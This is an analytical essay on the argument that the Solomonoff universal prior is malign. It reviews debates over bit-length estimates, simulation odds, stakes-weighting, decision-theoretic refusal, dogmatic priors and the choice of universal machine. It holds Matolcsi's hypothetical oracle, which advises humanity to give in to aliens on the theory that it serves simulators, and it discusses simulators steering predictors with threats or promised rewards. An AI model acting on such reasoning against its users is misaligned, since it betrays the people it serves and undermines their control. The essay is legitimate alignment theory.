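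Christiano also argues that civilisations can spend less effort on average by deciding at random whether to make the attempt. In his exchange with Michael Cohen under Cohen's 2021 *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he imagines a civilisation that makes the attempt with a probability of 1% and otherwise ignores it. This lowers its weight by only about 7 bits. Cohen objects that sensible agents don't behave like this. Someone who cares about a thing 1% as much as everything else doesn't devote everything to it one time in a hundred. Each such step may lower the weight by only a few bits, but Cohen thinks Christiano's story needs so many of them that the agents' own goals explain almost nothing.

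Some civilisations may also hold back because they could be victims. If everyone lives in some program and is trying to find out which one, a malign prior would harm potential manipulators too. They might all do better if nobody manipulated anyone, and nostalgebraist suggests that they could all see this and refrain. Xu had considered a similar outcome, in which everyone distrusts the universal prior, so nobody uses it and there is nobody to manipulate. He notes that this breaks down if some universes contain people who rely on the prior without having thought of the danger. Such a defence protects a naive user only if manipulators don't know that the user is naive.

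### Getting the output read

To influence a prediction, manipulators must control the part of their universe that the program reads, which may be physically difficult. For example, a very simple rule might read one cell of a cellular automaton at every tick, far faster than anyone inside could simulate Earth. Xu replies that the manipulators could finish the simulation first and then play back the results at full speed. If their physics doesn't allow anyone to set a cell freely at every tick, they have to use a slower channel with a longer description, which lengthens their hypothesis but doesn't rule it out.

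Cohen's deeper objection is that the inhabitants of a universe run by a Turing machine never see any evidence of what the machine outputs. In his model, the universe exists on the machine's work tapes, and the predictor reads a separate output tape that has no effect on the work tapes. For every machine that writes a 1 in given circumstances, an equally simple one with the same inhabitants writes a 0 instead. He describes a small machine that can be in 80 circumstances and might write a 0, a 1 or nothing in each. This gives 3^80, or about 10^38, possible output rules, and the inhabitants cannot tell them apart. If they build a beacon somewhere prominent, they are assuming that prominence in their world affects what the machine outputs.

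Christiano replies that the manipulators don't need to know the output rule. Suppose they encode our whole data stream, plus a false next bit, as flashes of light, using one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A rule that swaps the frequencies outputs our data with every bit reversed, which contradicts our observations from the start, so updating eliminates it. The rules that survive have decoded the message correctly so far, and they will also decode the false bit as intended. Not knowing the output rule therefore reduces the manipulators' weight, but it doesn't make them push our predictions in the opposite direction from the one they intend.

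In response, Cohen withdrew the claim that the inhabitants are totally ignorant. They can infer that the output is fairly simple to describe given their world, so writing out a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere makes it a little more likely to appear in the output. He still expected their influence to be extremely limited, and he gave numerical estimates. The ranges are his 50% intervals for what each estimate would become if he worked on it for an hour.

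| What the program must specify | Guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A civilisation emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not started by then | 18 | 10–30 |
| The civilisation guesses a controllable output correctly | 40 | 18–150 |
| It decides to imitate important data streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| It decides to deviate at some point | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for manipulators | 96 | |
| A program that searches for important data streams directly | 30 | 18–100 |

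Both kinds of program then need the same number of bits to pick out our stream. With these figures, the honest program has a 66-bit advantage, a factor of about 7 × 10^19. Cohen soon cut the third guess from 40 bits to 25, which still leaves an advantage of 51 bits.

Christiano would replace the first three rows with the single search for a controllable pattern from his simpler comparison, which he expects to need fewer bits than the direct search. The next two rows add up to 20 bits, which means that one civilisation in a million makes the attempt. He finds this surprisingly low but not indefensible. If Cohen is right about those 20 bits and about the 30 for the direct search, the search for a controllable pattern has to take fewer than 10 bits for manipulators to win. Christiano thinks this search could also avoid much of the 15-bit penalty, because a search for deliberate signals mostly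 finds civilisations that have already decided to send them.

### Knowing what the manipulators want

A commenter on Cole Wyeth's April 2025 post, *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, argues that merely being in a simulation reveals nothing about the simulators' values. For any possible goal, some possible world contains simulators who have it, so a predictor that believes it is in a simulation has no reason to expect one intervention over another.

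Wyeth replies that the predictor weights these worlds unequally. If only one simple universe contains manipulators, the universal prior will predict what they want, although anyone with limited computing power might find it hard to work out. If several do, the manipulators' values may still have enough in common to push its predictions in the same direction.

How much the objection matters depends on how the manipulators are supposed to influence the predictor. In Christiano's original argument, they print bits, and a predictor that runs their program receives those bits without having to know anyone's motives. In other versions, the predictor concludes that it is probably in a simulation and tries to please the simulators. The objection applies fully to these versions, because the predictor has to work out what the simulators want.

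Steiner relies on a similar point when he argues that the problem is minor. He first expected the universal prior to be safe, because the complicated worlds that might be targets far outnumber the simple worlds that could produce manipulators. He changed his mind after comparing the lengths of the programs.

Steiner estimates that a person receives about 10^16 bits of sensory data in a lifetime, whereas a program listing the state of every electron on Earth would need around 10^51. The honest program therefore has to simulate the whole universe, whose laws might take only a few hundred bits. It also needs rules for recognising and reading a particular kind of observer, and a code that picks out one such observer from all the similar ones. Steiner expects the manipulators to need about as many bits for the laws and the rules, but fewer for the code, because they only have to pick out one observer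 among those who use the universal prior.

If only one person in our universe consults an oracle for the universal prior, the manipulators need very few bits to single out that person, so they easily outweigh the honest program. If every similar observer consults one, the manipulators need as many bits as the honest program does, and any given consultation is probably safe. On his account, the danger is greatest for the first person to find an oracle and use it for a crucial decision.

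Nobody has such an oracle, and Steiner doubts that the problem carries over to approximations, because neural networks and time-limited predictors are not directly influenced by universes they cannot simulate. A system could reason about manipulators in the abstract, but he thinks it would rarely be able to tell which bits they would want to print. He allows for exceptions. For example, if a 1 would set off a bomb that destroys the universe, most manipulators would presumably prefer a 0.

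A reviewer of Xu's essay takes the opposite view, arguing that the danger extends to any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations, describes its observations from outside the world, and can work out what kinds of civilisation arise in simple universes. Steiner and the reviewer disagree mostly about whether anyone could learn enough about those civilisations without simulating them. A reasoner that could learn this would have to take the civilisations into account even if it never ran their program.

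### Wyeth's demands and the effect of time

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument. He came to think that it contains no obvious logical flaw, partly because the universal prior doesn't expect the predictor to be a physical part of the world. But he also lists what it demands of the manipulators' universe, which he calls Adversaria:

- Its description must be short.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program had to specify intelligence directly, it could more simply use that specification to point to the predictor.
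- Life must evolve fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may need too many bits. Wyeth credits this point to Abram Demski.
- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other possible universes.
- They must have enough computing power to run the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with other manipulators, which is difficult because none of them can compute the universal prior.

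The predictor's universe, which Wyeth calls Predictoria, must be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's inhabitants must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least approximately.

The requirement that life arise early may be less severe than it looks, since a reading rule can specify a late time that has a short description. The requirement of motivation is harder to assess. Wyeth suspects that caring about all mathematically possible universes is a philosophical mistake. If so, an advanced civilisation might be less likely to make it than a primitive one.

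Even if Adversaria meets every demand, Wyeth expects it to lose probability over time. If the predictor is in one of Adversaria's simulations, an intervention might follow any decisive moment. Each time such a moment passes without one, the simulation hypothesis loses some probability. If the chance of an intervention under that hypothesis is 10% at each decisive moment, each uneventful one reduces its lead by about 0.15 bits, and a 20-bit lead disappears after roughly 130 of them.

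Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, suggests that simulators could avoid this loss by stopping the simulation after each intervention and starting another from a history in which no intervention has happened yet. There would then always be simulations that match what the real predictor has seen. Wyeth answers that a complete hypothesis must also specify when the intervention happens. The weights of all hypotheses sum to at most one, so the total weight of those with interventions after time t must shrink towards zero as t grows. The honest hypothesis keeps its original weight and eventually outweighs them.

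Wyeth adds that decisive moments with short descriptions must become rare. At most about two million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, because only that many such bit strings exist. For a predictor that makes one observation per second, this is less than 7% of the first year's observations and less than 0.07% of the first century's. But some moments in the very distant future also have short descriptions, so the manipulators' weight can fall extremely slowly. Wyeth accepts that fear of Adversaria could affect decisions for many years, particularly around important moments.

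One of Xu's reviewers draws a stronger conclusion from the error bound and argues that enough data before the first important question must eliminate the manipulators. But nobody can calculate how much data is enough, and the bound doesn't cover worlds that respond to the predictor's own output. Someone replied that manipulators could behave perfectly on everything except important decisions that provide no feedback. More ordinary data would not expose them, and a correction after a catastrophe would be useless.

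Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. That seems reasonable for predictors with limited computing power, because the argument for malignity requires many separate conditions to hold and the speed objection weakens it badly in that setting. For an idealised predictor with the exact universal prior, the case against malignity is much weaker, since it rests only on Cohen's bit estimates and doubts about what distant civilisations would want.

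### What a reader has to believe

Anyone who accepts the argument for a particular predictor has to accept every condition in this table.

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The predictor takes very slow programs seriously, by running them or by reasoning about them. | It runs hypotheses under a time limit and ignores the rest. |
| A universe with a short description produces a civilisation with vast computing power. | Intelligent life needs long laws or a long starting pattern. |
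| The civilisation can reproduce the predictor's data almost perfectly. | An exact history costs too much to simulate, or simulating other users of the prior leads to a regress. |
| It wants influence over other universes enough to pay for it. | It prefers to spend its resources at home, or refrains so that others will too. |
| The outputs it can control have more combined weight than the honest hypothesis, after it pays for motive and for picking out our stream. | The honest hypothesis can find important data streams in fewer bits. |
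| Rival manipulators don't discourage one another from trying. | The attempt is expensive, and each expects the others to cancel its influence. |
| A decisive moment arrives while manipulators still have enough weight, and feedback comes too late to help. | Their weight has already run out, or users can reverse the decision. |

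## Deciding what counts as success when reality may be adversarial

Suppose a prior makes it a million times more likely that we live in a manipulator's simulation than in an unsimulated world. If those odds are right, a predictor should expect the simulators to interfere. Wyeth raises this challenge at the start of *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, where he writes that he had long thought that if the universal prior gives simulators serious weight, we should too, and their influence is then "not really an attack at all".

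Anyone who wants to repair a prior has to answer him, because the repair depends on what has gone wrong. There are three possibilities:

- The prior gives manipulators more weight than they deserve.
- The prior gives them the right weight, and they really do control what we observe.
- The predictor's probability is right for the predictor but wrong for its users, who have different evidence about their own existence.

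### Too much weight, or the right amount

Wyeth changed his mind partly because he came to think that the universal prior wrongly leaves out something we know, which is that whatever is making the predictions is a physical thing, such as a brain or a computer. Under this prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the honest hypothesis needs bits to specify a sensor attached to a reasoner. Manipulators only care about decision makers, so their hypothesis includes much of this information without needing extra bits.

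He compares the result to an argument for God aimed at someone who believes that minds are separate from matter. According to that argument, it is surprising that you are a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps another thinking being made the universe and takes an interest in you, and you should find out what God wants. The argument only works on someone who is surprised to be thinking. Vanessa Kosoy's physicalist approach tries to correct the mistake by making the predictor part of the world that each hypothesis describes.

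Correcting the mistake could reverse the odds. In the earlier example, manipulators had a 20-bit lead. If 30 bits of the honest hypothesis's length came from this undeserved penalty, removing them would put it ahead by about a thousand to one.

One commenter on Wyeth's post argued that any prior that is wrong by a few orders of magnitude has the same weakness. The inhabitants of the overweighted worlds can promise the predictor a reward, and it will give up its own world for too little because it thinks it probably lives in one of theirs. Wyeth replied that the predictor learns from experience when the promised reward doesn't arrive. The commenter answered that the predictor may already have done something irreversible by then, such as handing over power. Wyeth had also pointed out that threats can stay credible for longer than promises. Simulators only have to carry out a threat if the predictor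 disobeys, so an obedient predictor never discovers that the threat was empty.

If the prior gives manipulators the right weight, a forecast that leaves them out is less accurate. The users would be in the simulation too, and they may want to know what the simulators will reward. But nobody inside can tell whether that weight is right or too high, because the observations are identical in both cases until someone intervenes.

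### An oracle and a farmer

The users' evidence can also differ from the predictor's. David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity is in a territorial dispute with a neighbouring alien civilisation, and asks the oracle how likely the president is to approve, ten years later, of how humanity handled the crisis if it goes to war or if it gives in.

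By any ordinary calculation, war is more likely to leave the president satisfied. But the oracle realises that a civilisation could, with little computation, simulate a short episode containing only an oracle and its observations. There could be millions of these simulations for every real crisis, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in one. It then infers that one natural reason to run them is to influence oracles in unsimulated worlds, which will reason the same way.

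Next the oracle estimates what the simulators want. Human values are rather unusual among the civilisations it expects to exist, and the aliens' values are more common. The simulators would therefore probably show the president approving if an oracle recommended giving in, and disapproving if it recommended war. The oracle reports that giving in is more likely to win approval, and humanity follows its advice.

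A farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens asks the oracle why it did this. He objects that nobody who only wanted to fool an oracle would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he existed, but all it has ever observed of him is one sentence.

Both of them can be reasoning correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that for every real crisis there are a million simulations containing only the oracle and one simulation containing everybody. The oracle's odds of being in a simulation are then about a million to one. The farmer knows that he exists, which rules out the million small simulations, so his odds are even. He can't pass this evidence on to the oracle, because a simulated oracle would receive the same message from a farmer who didn't exist.

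The designers could tell the oracle to assume that its users exist. Matolcsi thinks this would help but wouldn't solve the problem. The resources needed to simulate everyone on Earth might still be small compared with what simulators could gain by influencing a decision that shapes a whole universe's future. The users and the oracle could then agree that they were all probably in a simulation, and the oracle might give the same advice.

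A commenter objected that nobody can know what simulators want. Matolcsi answered that simulators with different goals would still all like us to hand power to an AI that works out what they want and serves them.

Matolcsi also claims the argument doesn't need Solomonoff's prior. His simulators dominate the oracle's beliefs by running many simulations. In Christiano's version, one simulation may be enough if it is in an easily specified place in a simple universe. A prior like Solomonoff's comes in only because an infinite universe contains infinitely many real crises and infinitely many simulated ones, and the oracle needs some way to weight them. If intelligent life can't arise in very simple universes, the argument can rely instead on simulators in a universe like ours.

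If he is right, a new prior won't remove the danger by itself, because a predictor could reach the same conclusion from any prior that lets it reason about simulations. The danger would then depend on whether that reasoning is sound.

### How likely a simulation is

The oracle's first step comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, which holds that at least one of three claims is true: humanity will very probably go extinct before it becomes technologically mature; mature civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history; or we are almost certainly in a simulation. Bostrom estimated that a single planet-sized computer could simulate the mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. A mature civilisation could therefore run enormous numbers of these simulations.

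Bostrom doesn't claim that we are in a simulation, because he sees no strong reason to favour one of the three claims over the others. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in the journal *Analysis*, puts his probability that we are simulated at around 20% and that of the philosopher David Chalmers at about 25%. These probabilities are high for such a strange idea, but far below odds of a million to one in favour.

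To conclude that we are probably simulated, we would need evidence that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones. But if we are simulated, we have never observed the unsimulated world and know very little about how many simulations it contains. In *Simulation Expectation* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas avoids this problem by first supposing that we are not simulated. Our ordinary evidence about computers and people would then be evidence about the unsimulated world, and we could use it to estimate how many simulations our descendants might run.

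Thomas then argues that the odds that we are simulated are at least the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, calculated by assuming that we are unsimulated. Under that assumption, his example has a 90% chance that nobody simulates people like us and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.1 × 100, or 10.

The odds that we are simulated are also 10 to 1. If being unsimulated in a world with simulations has a weight of 1, then being unsimulated in a world without them has a weight of 9, because that combination is nine times as likely. Being simulated has a weight of 100, because there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The odds are therefore 100 to 10, so a 10% chance that anyone runs simulations is enough to make it likely that we are in one.

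The argument assumes that we are equally likely to be any of the people whose situation fits our evidence, so its conclusion depends heavily on whom we count. Thomas counts people living on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. If we count only people who share every detail of our evidence, there may be hardly any simulated people among them. If we count a broader group, we may leave out evidence that we are not simulated. For example, we think we know that most of the universe was lifeless for billions of years, and a simulation would probably only make it look that way. Whether this is evidence against being simulated depends on whether we know it or only know how things appear. Thomas defends his argument only tentatively on this point.

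*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* gives a reason to think that mature civilisations won't run many simulations. A simulated civilisation that starts its own simulation adds to the load on the computers that run it, which could exceed their capacity or lead their operators to shut everything down. A civilisation that wants to survive and can't be sure it is unsimulated therefore has a reason not to start a simulation.

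This is a decent argument against large simulations full of conscious people who could create further simulations. It is a much weaker argument against the simulations manipulators need. The paper suggests that anyone who wants simulations for intelligence purposes could use shorter ones with no conscious inhabitants, and a brief simulation of one oracle is much closer to this second kind.

Even if we accept Thomas's odds, being in a simulation is harmless to a predictor unless the simulators interfere. Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 and one simulation in a hundred is manipulative. Manipulative simulations then get 0.1 of every 11 units of probability, or about 0.9%. If the other simulations run as an unsimulated world would, the predictor makes the same forecasts for them. For the attack to work, the predictor has to believe that manipulative simulations make up a large share of all simulations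 of important decisions. Matolcsi told a commenter that he thinks the basic simulation argument is strong, but that he considers this further assumption speculative and has low confidence in it.

### Weighing probabilities by what is at stake

Matolcsi thinks the humans' biggest mistake was to ask for a probability. Their decision about the aliens affects a large part of the universe if they are in an unsimulated world, but only the small amount of computing power the simulators have given them if they are in a simulation. They should therefore multiply the probability of each situation by how much their decision matters there.

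Suppose an agent is a million times more likely to be in a simulation than in base reality, the world that nobody is simulating, but a billion times as much is at stake in base reality. If we multiply the odds by the stakes, acting for the simulation has a weight of 1,000,000 × 1, and acting for base reality has a weight of 1 × 1,000,000,000. Acting for base reality therefore has a thousand times the weight, even though the agent almost certainly doesn't live there.

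Matolcsi applies this to himself. He thinks there's a decent chance that he is in a brief simulation of someone writing about simulations, and that a message thanking him for his work will appear in the sky when he finishes. But he wouldn't accept a $100 bet on it, because the money would be worthless if the simulation were about to end.

Weighting decisions by their importance should work against simulators who rely on outnumbering the real predictor. Suppose a civilisation has total resources R and runs N simulations that each use c, so N × c is at most R. Simulated predictors then outnumber the real one by N to 1. If a decision's importance is proportional to the resources it affects, the real decision matters R/c times as much as a simulated one. Since R/c is at least N, the difference in stakes is large enough to offset the difference in numbers.

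This calculation assumes that the simulators have about as many resources as the civilisation they simulate. If they live in a far bigger universe, N can exceed R/c. Matolcsi replies that decisions in that bigger universe would matter even more, but this reply only helps if somebody there faces the same choice.

The universal prior has no such limit, because its odds come from description lengths. A billion is about 2^30, so weighing by stakes shifts the odds by 30 bits in this example, enough to overcome the 20-bit lead in the earlier worked example. But if the manipulators' reading rule took 100 bits instead of 430, their lead would be 350 bits, and 320 would remain after the adjustment. Matolcsi regards his version and Christiano's as essentially the same argument, but his remedy works much better on his own version.

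### Stakes need a prior too

A commenter objected that we still need a prior over worlds to calculate how much a decision matters. In an expected value calculation, only the product of probability and stakes matters. If we make a world a thousand times less probable and a thousand times more important, every decision stays the same. So someone who doesn't know how to weight possible worlds can't get rid of the difficulty by moving it from the probabilities to the stakes.

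In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), Matolcsi examines what these probabilities mean. He tries to define a person's probability for an event as the odds at which they would bet either way, and finds that the answer depends on the prize. His example is the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. If she bets money every time she wakes, she breaks even at odds that give heads a probability of 1/3, because she bets twice when the coin lands tails.

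Now suppose the prize is a piece of chocolate. Each time she wakes, she can choose to get it if the coin landed heads, or to get it with an independent probability p. If she thinks that eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it is no better than eating it once, she only cares about getting at least one piece. Betting on heads gives her a chance of 1/2. The alternative gives her a chance of p after heads and 1 − (1 − p)² after tails, which average to 1/2 when p is about 0.382. Her "probability" of heads therefore depends on how she values repeated experiences.

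He also tries a prize that nothing on Earth can affect, such as a happy planet appearing far away. This works for bets on rain or inflation. But for a bet on whether we are in a simulation, we would have to decide whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. He now refuses to give probabilities for such questions and asks which action the answer is supposed to guide.

One commenter replied that these examples count against particular ways of defining probability, and that everyone has to start from some prior. That seems right, since Matolcsi's own method still has to weight the worlds that an action affects. But his question is useful to anyone designing a predictor, because answering it requires them to say which decisions the probabilities are for.

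A later post in the same series, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), treats the weighting of worlds as a value judgement, like other moral judgements. *PSA*, a post about how to weight possible worlds, finds drawbacks both in weighting them by how much we care about them and in weighting them by simplicity. Weighting by simplicity depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, and implies that people matter more if they are easier to locate. Weighting by how much we care makes our probabilities depend on our preferences, which seems unmotivated.

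### Rewards outside the simulation

Simulators can also raise the stakes on their side, perhaps by promising a simulated predictor's users resources in the outer universe if the predictor does what the simulators want. If the odds are a million to one in favor of being in a simulation, a credible promise worth more than a millionth of what is at stake in base reality would change the decision.

Matolcsi accepts this consequence. He thinks such an offer is "a fair deal" and should influence us, unlike a simulation that takes few resources and only changes the oracle's predictions. But whether the deal is fair depends on how likely the simulation is. If the prior makes it a thousand times too likely, an offer a thousandth of the appropriate size will be enough to influence the predictor. Weighing by stakes therefore can't be relied on to correct a prior that gives manipulators too much weight.

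In the later post, he does limit what a promise can achieve. He divides his concern among many ways of weighting worlds and caps the value each can contribute. For example, he gives a weight of about 1 in 10,000 to acting as if an existing religion were true, and an infinite reward in heaven can't raise that weight. This stops an improbable simulator from winning by promising an infinite amount, but it doesn't stop one that already has a large share of his concern.

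Matolcsi also expects every formally defined weighting to be open to tricks. If places count for more when they are easier to describe, a civilisation could make itself count for more by building the biggest obelisk. Christiano's manipulators do much the same thing when they put their output where a short rule can locate it. Matolcsi would refuse to count the obelisk, and he accepts that this is a judgement call. A person can reason like this, but a designer who wants to prove something about a predictor has to define exactly what the predictor will exclude.

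### Refusing to be influenced

One commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that malign priors may be mainly a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes. Simulators only simulate us because they expect it to change what we do. If we were the kind of agent that ignored them, they would have no reason to simulate us, just as kidnappers have little reason to target a family that never pays ransom.

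The commenter sketched this more formally. Let A be an agent and M a manipulator that will simulate A's observations only if doing so would influence A. If A's policy is to ignore M, M doesn't run the simulation. Given that policy, the probability that A is in M's simulation is zero, so A favors the honest hypothesis.

Another commenter replied that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can reason in this way, and it gets that model from its prior. If the prior contains manipulators, the agent sees only that its model of the world starts to predict terrible results for most of the available actions. The agent could suspect that its beliefs have been manipulated against it, but that suspicion would come from the same prior. The two never agreed on what it would mean for the agent to disregard M's simulation, and neither had a formal definition.

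Refusal could still reduce the danger. If manipulators can tell that we would ignore them, they will spend less effort imitating our data, which lowers the weight of their hypothesis. To erase a 20-bit lead, our policy would have to make them about a million times less likely to choose our data stream. But users of a predictor see only its forecast, not how much of it comes from manipulators. Unless they can separate out that part, they can ignore the manipulators only by ignoring the whole forecast.

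Causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its actions cause, is not enough either. Wyeth expected such an agent to care only about the universe it believes it is in. But if the agent believes that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, obeying looks like the best way to cause a good result.

### Four criteria

One reader of Matolcsi's story proposed designing the oracle to give its makers accurate answers in base reality, whether or not it performs well in simulations. It is sensible to judge a prior the same way, by how well it serves its users if the honest hypothesis is true, even if that hypothesis is improbable. If we are in a manipulator's simulation, the predictor will fail to foresee the intervention. That is a real drawback, but usually an acceptable one if much more depends on our decisions in base reality. From here on, we compare repairs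 using four criteria based on this standard.

The first is reliability, which requires a guarantee that the predictor's forecasts become nearly as good as the honest hypothesis's if that hypothesis is true. The universal prior meets this criterion for computable worlds, with a total excess loss of at most K bits. An ideal guarantee would also cover worlds that no program on the list describes exactly.

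Manipulators should also have no material weight at decisive moments. Suppose they have a share w of the posterior and predict an event with probability m, while the remaining hypotheses give it probability h. The forecast is (1 − w) × h + w × m, which differs from h by at most w. Whether that difference is material depends on the decision. For example, engineers might cancel a launch if the chance of failure is above 2%. If the remaining hypotheses give a 1% chance of failure and manipulators with a 2% share predict certain failure, the combined forecast is 2.98%, and the engineers cancel. A reliable prior can fail this test, because the error bound doesn't determine when the errors occur.

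The third criterion is that a repair should still work when the predictor gets more computing power or better methods of reasoning. A predictor may be safe only because it can't infer that simulators might exist or what they would want, and a repair that relies on that inability could fail once the predictor improves. Matolcsi's oracle gives bad advice because it can infer both.

Finally, the prior has to be usable. Someone must be able to compute it or a good enough approximation, and it must give informative answers in time for important decisions. If a predictor gives no answers for these decisions, manipulators have no forecast to distort, but its users would have to decide without it.

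## Choosing the language in which hypotheses are written

A program's length depends on the universal machine that runs it, so a designer who worries about manipulators could look for a machine on which the manipulators' programs are long. Changing the machine can change the odds between two hypotheses, but no universal machine can reduce either one's weight to zero, because it can always run an interpreter for another machine. Xu illustrates this in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* with python^10, the invented language that deletes unrepeated letters. Even if python^10 had no command for running quoted text as ordinary Python, starting a long enough program with an interpreter for a less wasteful language would make it shorter.

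A favourable change in the odds might be enough. In the earlier worked example, the honest hypothesis needed 1,500 bits and the manipulators' hypothesis needed 1,480. Suppose a new machine has a built-in instruction that shortens the part of the honest hypothesis that reads our camera from 500 bits to 100, reducing the total to 1,100. Manipulators could use the same instruction to pick out our data, but this would shorten their hypothesis by at most 40 bits, so the honest hypothesis would be at least 340 bits shorter than theirs. Nobody knows how to write an instruction that finds one camera in a complete simulation of physics.

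### A universal prior that stops an agent from learning

Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a badly chosen machine can greatly harm the performance of an idealised agent called AIXI. At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It updates a universal prior over computable environments and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, giving less weight to more distant rewards. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. Its value is its expected future reward, scaled so that 1 means full reward at every remaining step.

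Leike and Hutter show how to make AIXI follow almost any policy:

1. Choose any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and a small number ε.
2. Take an ordinary universal prior and call its combined forecast ξ.
3. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it zero reward forever.
4. Form a new prior, ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

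The new prior is still universal, because every environment keeps a positive weight. Leike and Hutter call it dogmatic. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so updating never changes the odds between them. The posterior probability of ν stays at

(1/2) / (1/2 + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε).

If the agent deviates from π, it expects no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π whenever π's value is above ε.

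For example, let ε be 0.01, and suppose π has a value of 0.02 while another policy would actually earn 0.9. The agent is 99% sure that deviating from π leads to permanent punishment, so it values the better policy at about 0.009 and stays with π. A single deviation followed by any reward would refute ν, but the agent never deviates because it expects to earn less by doing so.

The agent can fail in this way while predicting very well. Its forecasts of its own policy's rewards converge on the truth, and it is wrong only about actions it never takes. The change of machine is also small by the usual measure. Leike and Hutter calculate that a program for the original machine needs about log₂(1/ε) extra bits on the dogmatic one, or seven bits when ε is 0.01. Seven bits of extra loss would hardly matter to someone who only wanted forecasts.

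Leike and Hutter show that if AIXI earns a reward for each bit it guesses correctly, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. They also show that an agent choosing between slot machines can get stuck on any machine that pays something. The result extends to any Bayesian agent whose environments respond to its actions, if the designer can reweight the prior freely. One exception is an agent that looks further and further ahead in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent. Another is an agent that guesses bits and cares only about its next reward, since it expects to lose nothing by deviating when the policy's next guess looks wrong.

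The theorem proves that universality alone doesn't make a prior good for acting, but it doesn't show that an ordinary programming language would produce a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter deliberately build the threat into the machine, and say we should consider the resulting machines unnatural. Christiano's argument, however, describes how a similar threat could arise without anyone building it into the machine. Simulators who punish disobedience and have a million-to-one lead would affect an agent much as ν does when ε is one in a million.

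An agent that explores more can escape the effects of a badly chosen universal machine. Leike and Hutter describe BayesExp, a policy by Tor Lattimore whose average performance approaches the best possible whichever universal machine is used. To do this, it must take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also approach the best possible performance by walking into a trap, because even the best policy gets very little reward once the agent is trapped.

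### Convergence or computability

Even if a designer can't justify any particular machine, the choice almost never matters in the long run for exact universal priors. Each of these priors gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it, so none rules out anything that another allows. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the predictions of any two will almost surely converge as they receive the same data, but Sterkenburg notes that for any two there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge.

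But nobody can compute an exact universal prior, and its computable substitutes don't have this property. By Putnam's argument, each substitute gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and different substitutes can rule out different sequences. Suppose one prior puts all its weight on a fair coin, while another puts half on the coin and half on endless 0s. After a thousand 0s, the first still gives the next 0 a probability of 50%, while the second gives it almost 100%. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to the two ending up in maximal disagreement, however much shared evidence they are updated on.

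Under the exact universal prior, the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate, but nobody can use that prior because it cannot be computed. With a computable approximation, both the choice of machine and the method of approximation may matter forever. Defenders of the universal prior could accept only approximations that converge with one another, but all of these would have to rule out some of the same computable sequences from the start, which is the kind of assumption the prior was supposed to avoid.

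It is hard to see what would make the exact prior the real prior of a person or machine that can act only on computable probabilities, even if someone argues that the approximations are only estimates of it.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for predictors that learn to approximate a universal prior. Suppose a predictor trains on worlds drawn from one machine's prior until its approximation error is at most η, and is then given worlds drawn from another machine's prior. If the two machines' description lengths differ by at most c bits, the predictor's average extra error is at most a constant multiple of c + 4^c × η. The factor 4^c is about a million when c is 10, but about 10^602 when c is 1,000, which makes the guarantee useless unless η is comparably small. The guarantee is also an average over worlds, so it does not rule out a disastrous error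 in any particular improbable world.

### The search for a natural machine

Anyone who wants to estimate the weight of manipulators has to choose a machine, because that weight depends on additive constants that differ between machines. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) quotes the common view that the choice is usually irrelevant, since it changes most theorems only by such a constant.

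Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* is the most ambitious attempt to find a natural machine. It starts from a rigged machine like the one described earlier, which has a one-bit program for a chosen string, here a million random bits. The rigged machine needs only one extra bit to imitate a normal machine, but a normal machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate the rigged one. Müller proposes that unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to imitate.

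Müller tried to measure how natural each universal machine is by imagining a random walk among them. A machine reads a random bit and from then on behaves like some other machine, so the walk moves to that machine and repeats the process. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would measure how natural the machines are. Müller proved that it doesn't settle by constructing an endless series of machines in which each turns into the next with a probability that approaches 1 so quickly that the walk may never return.

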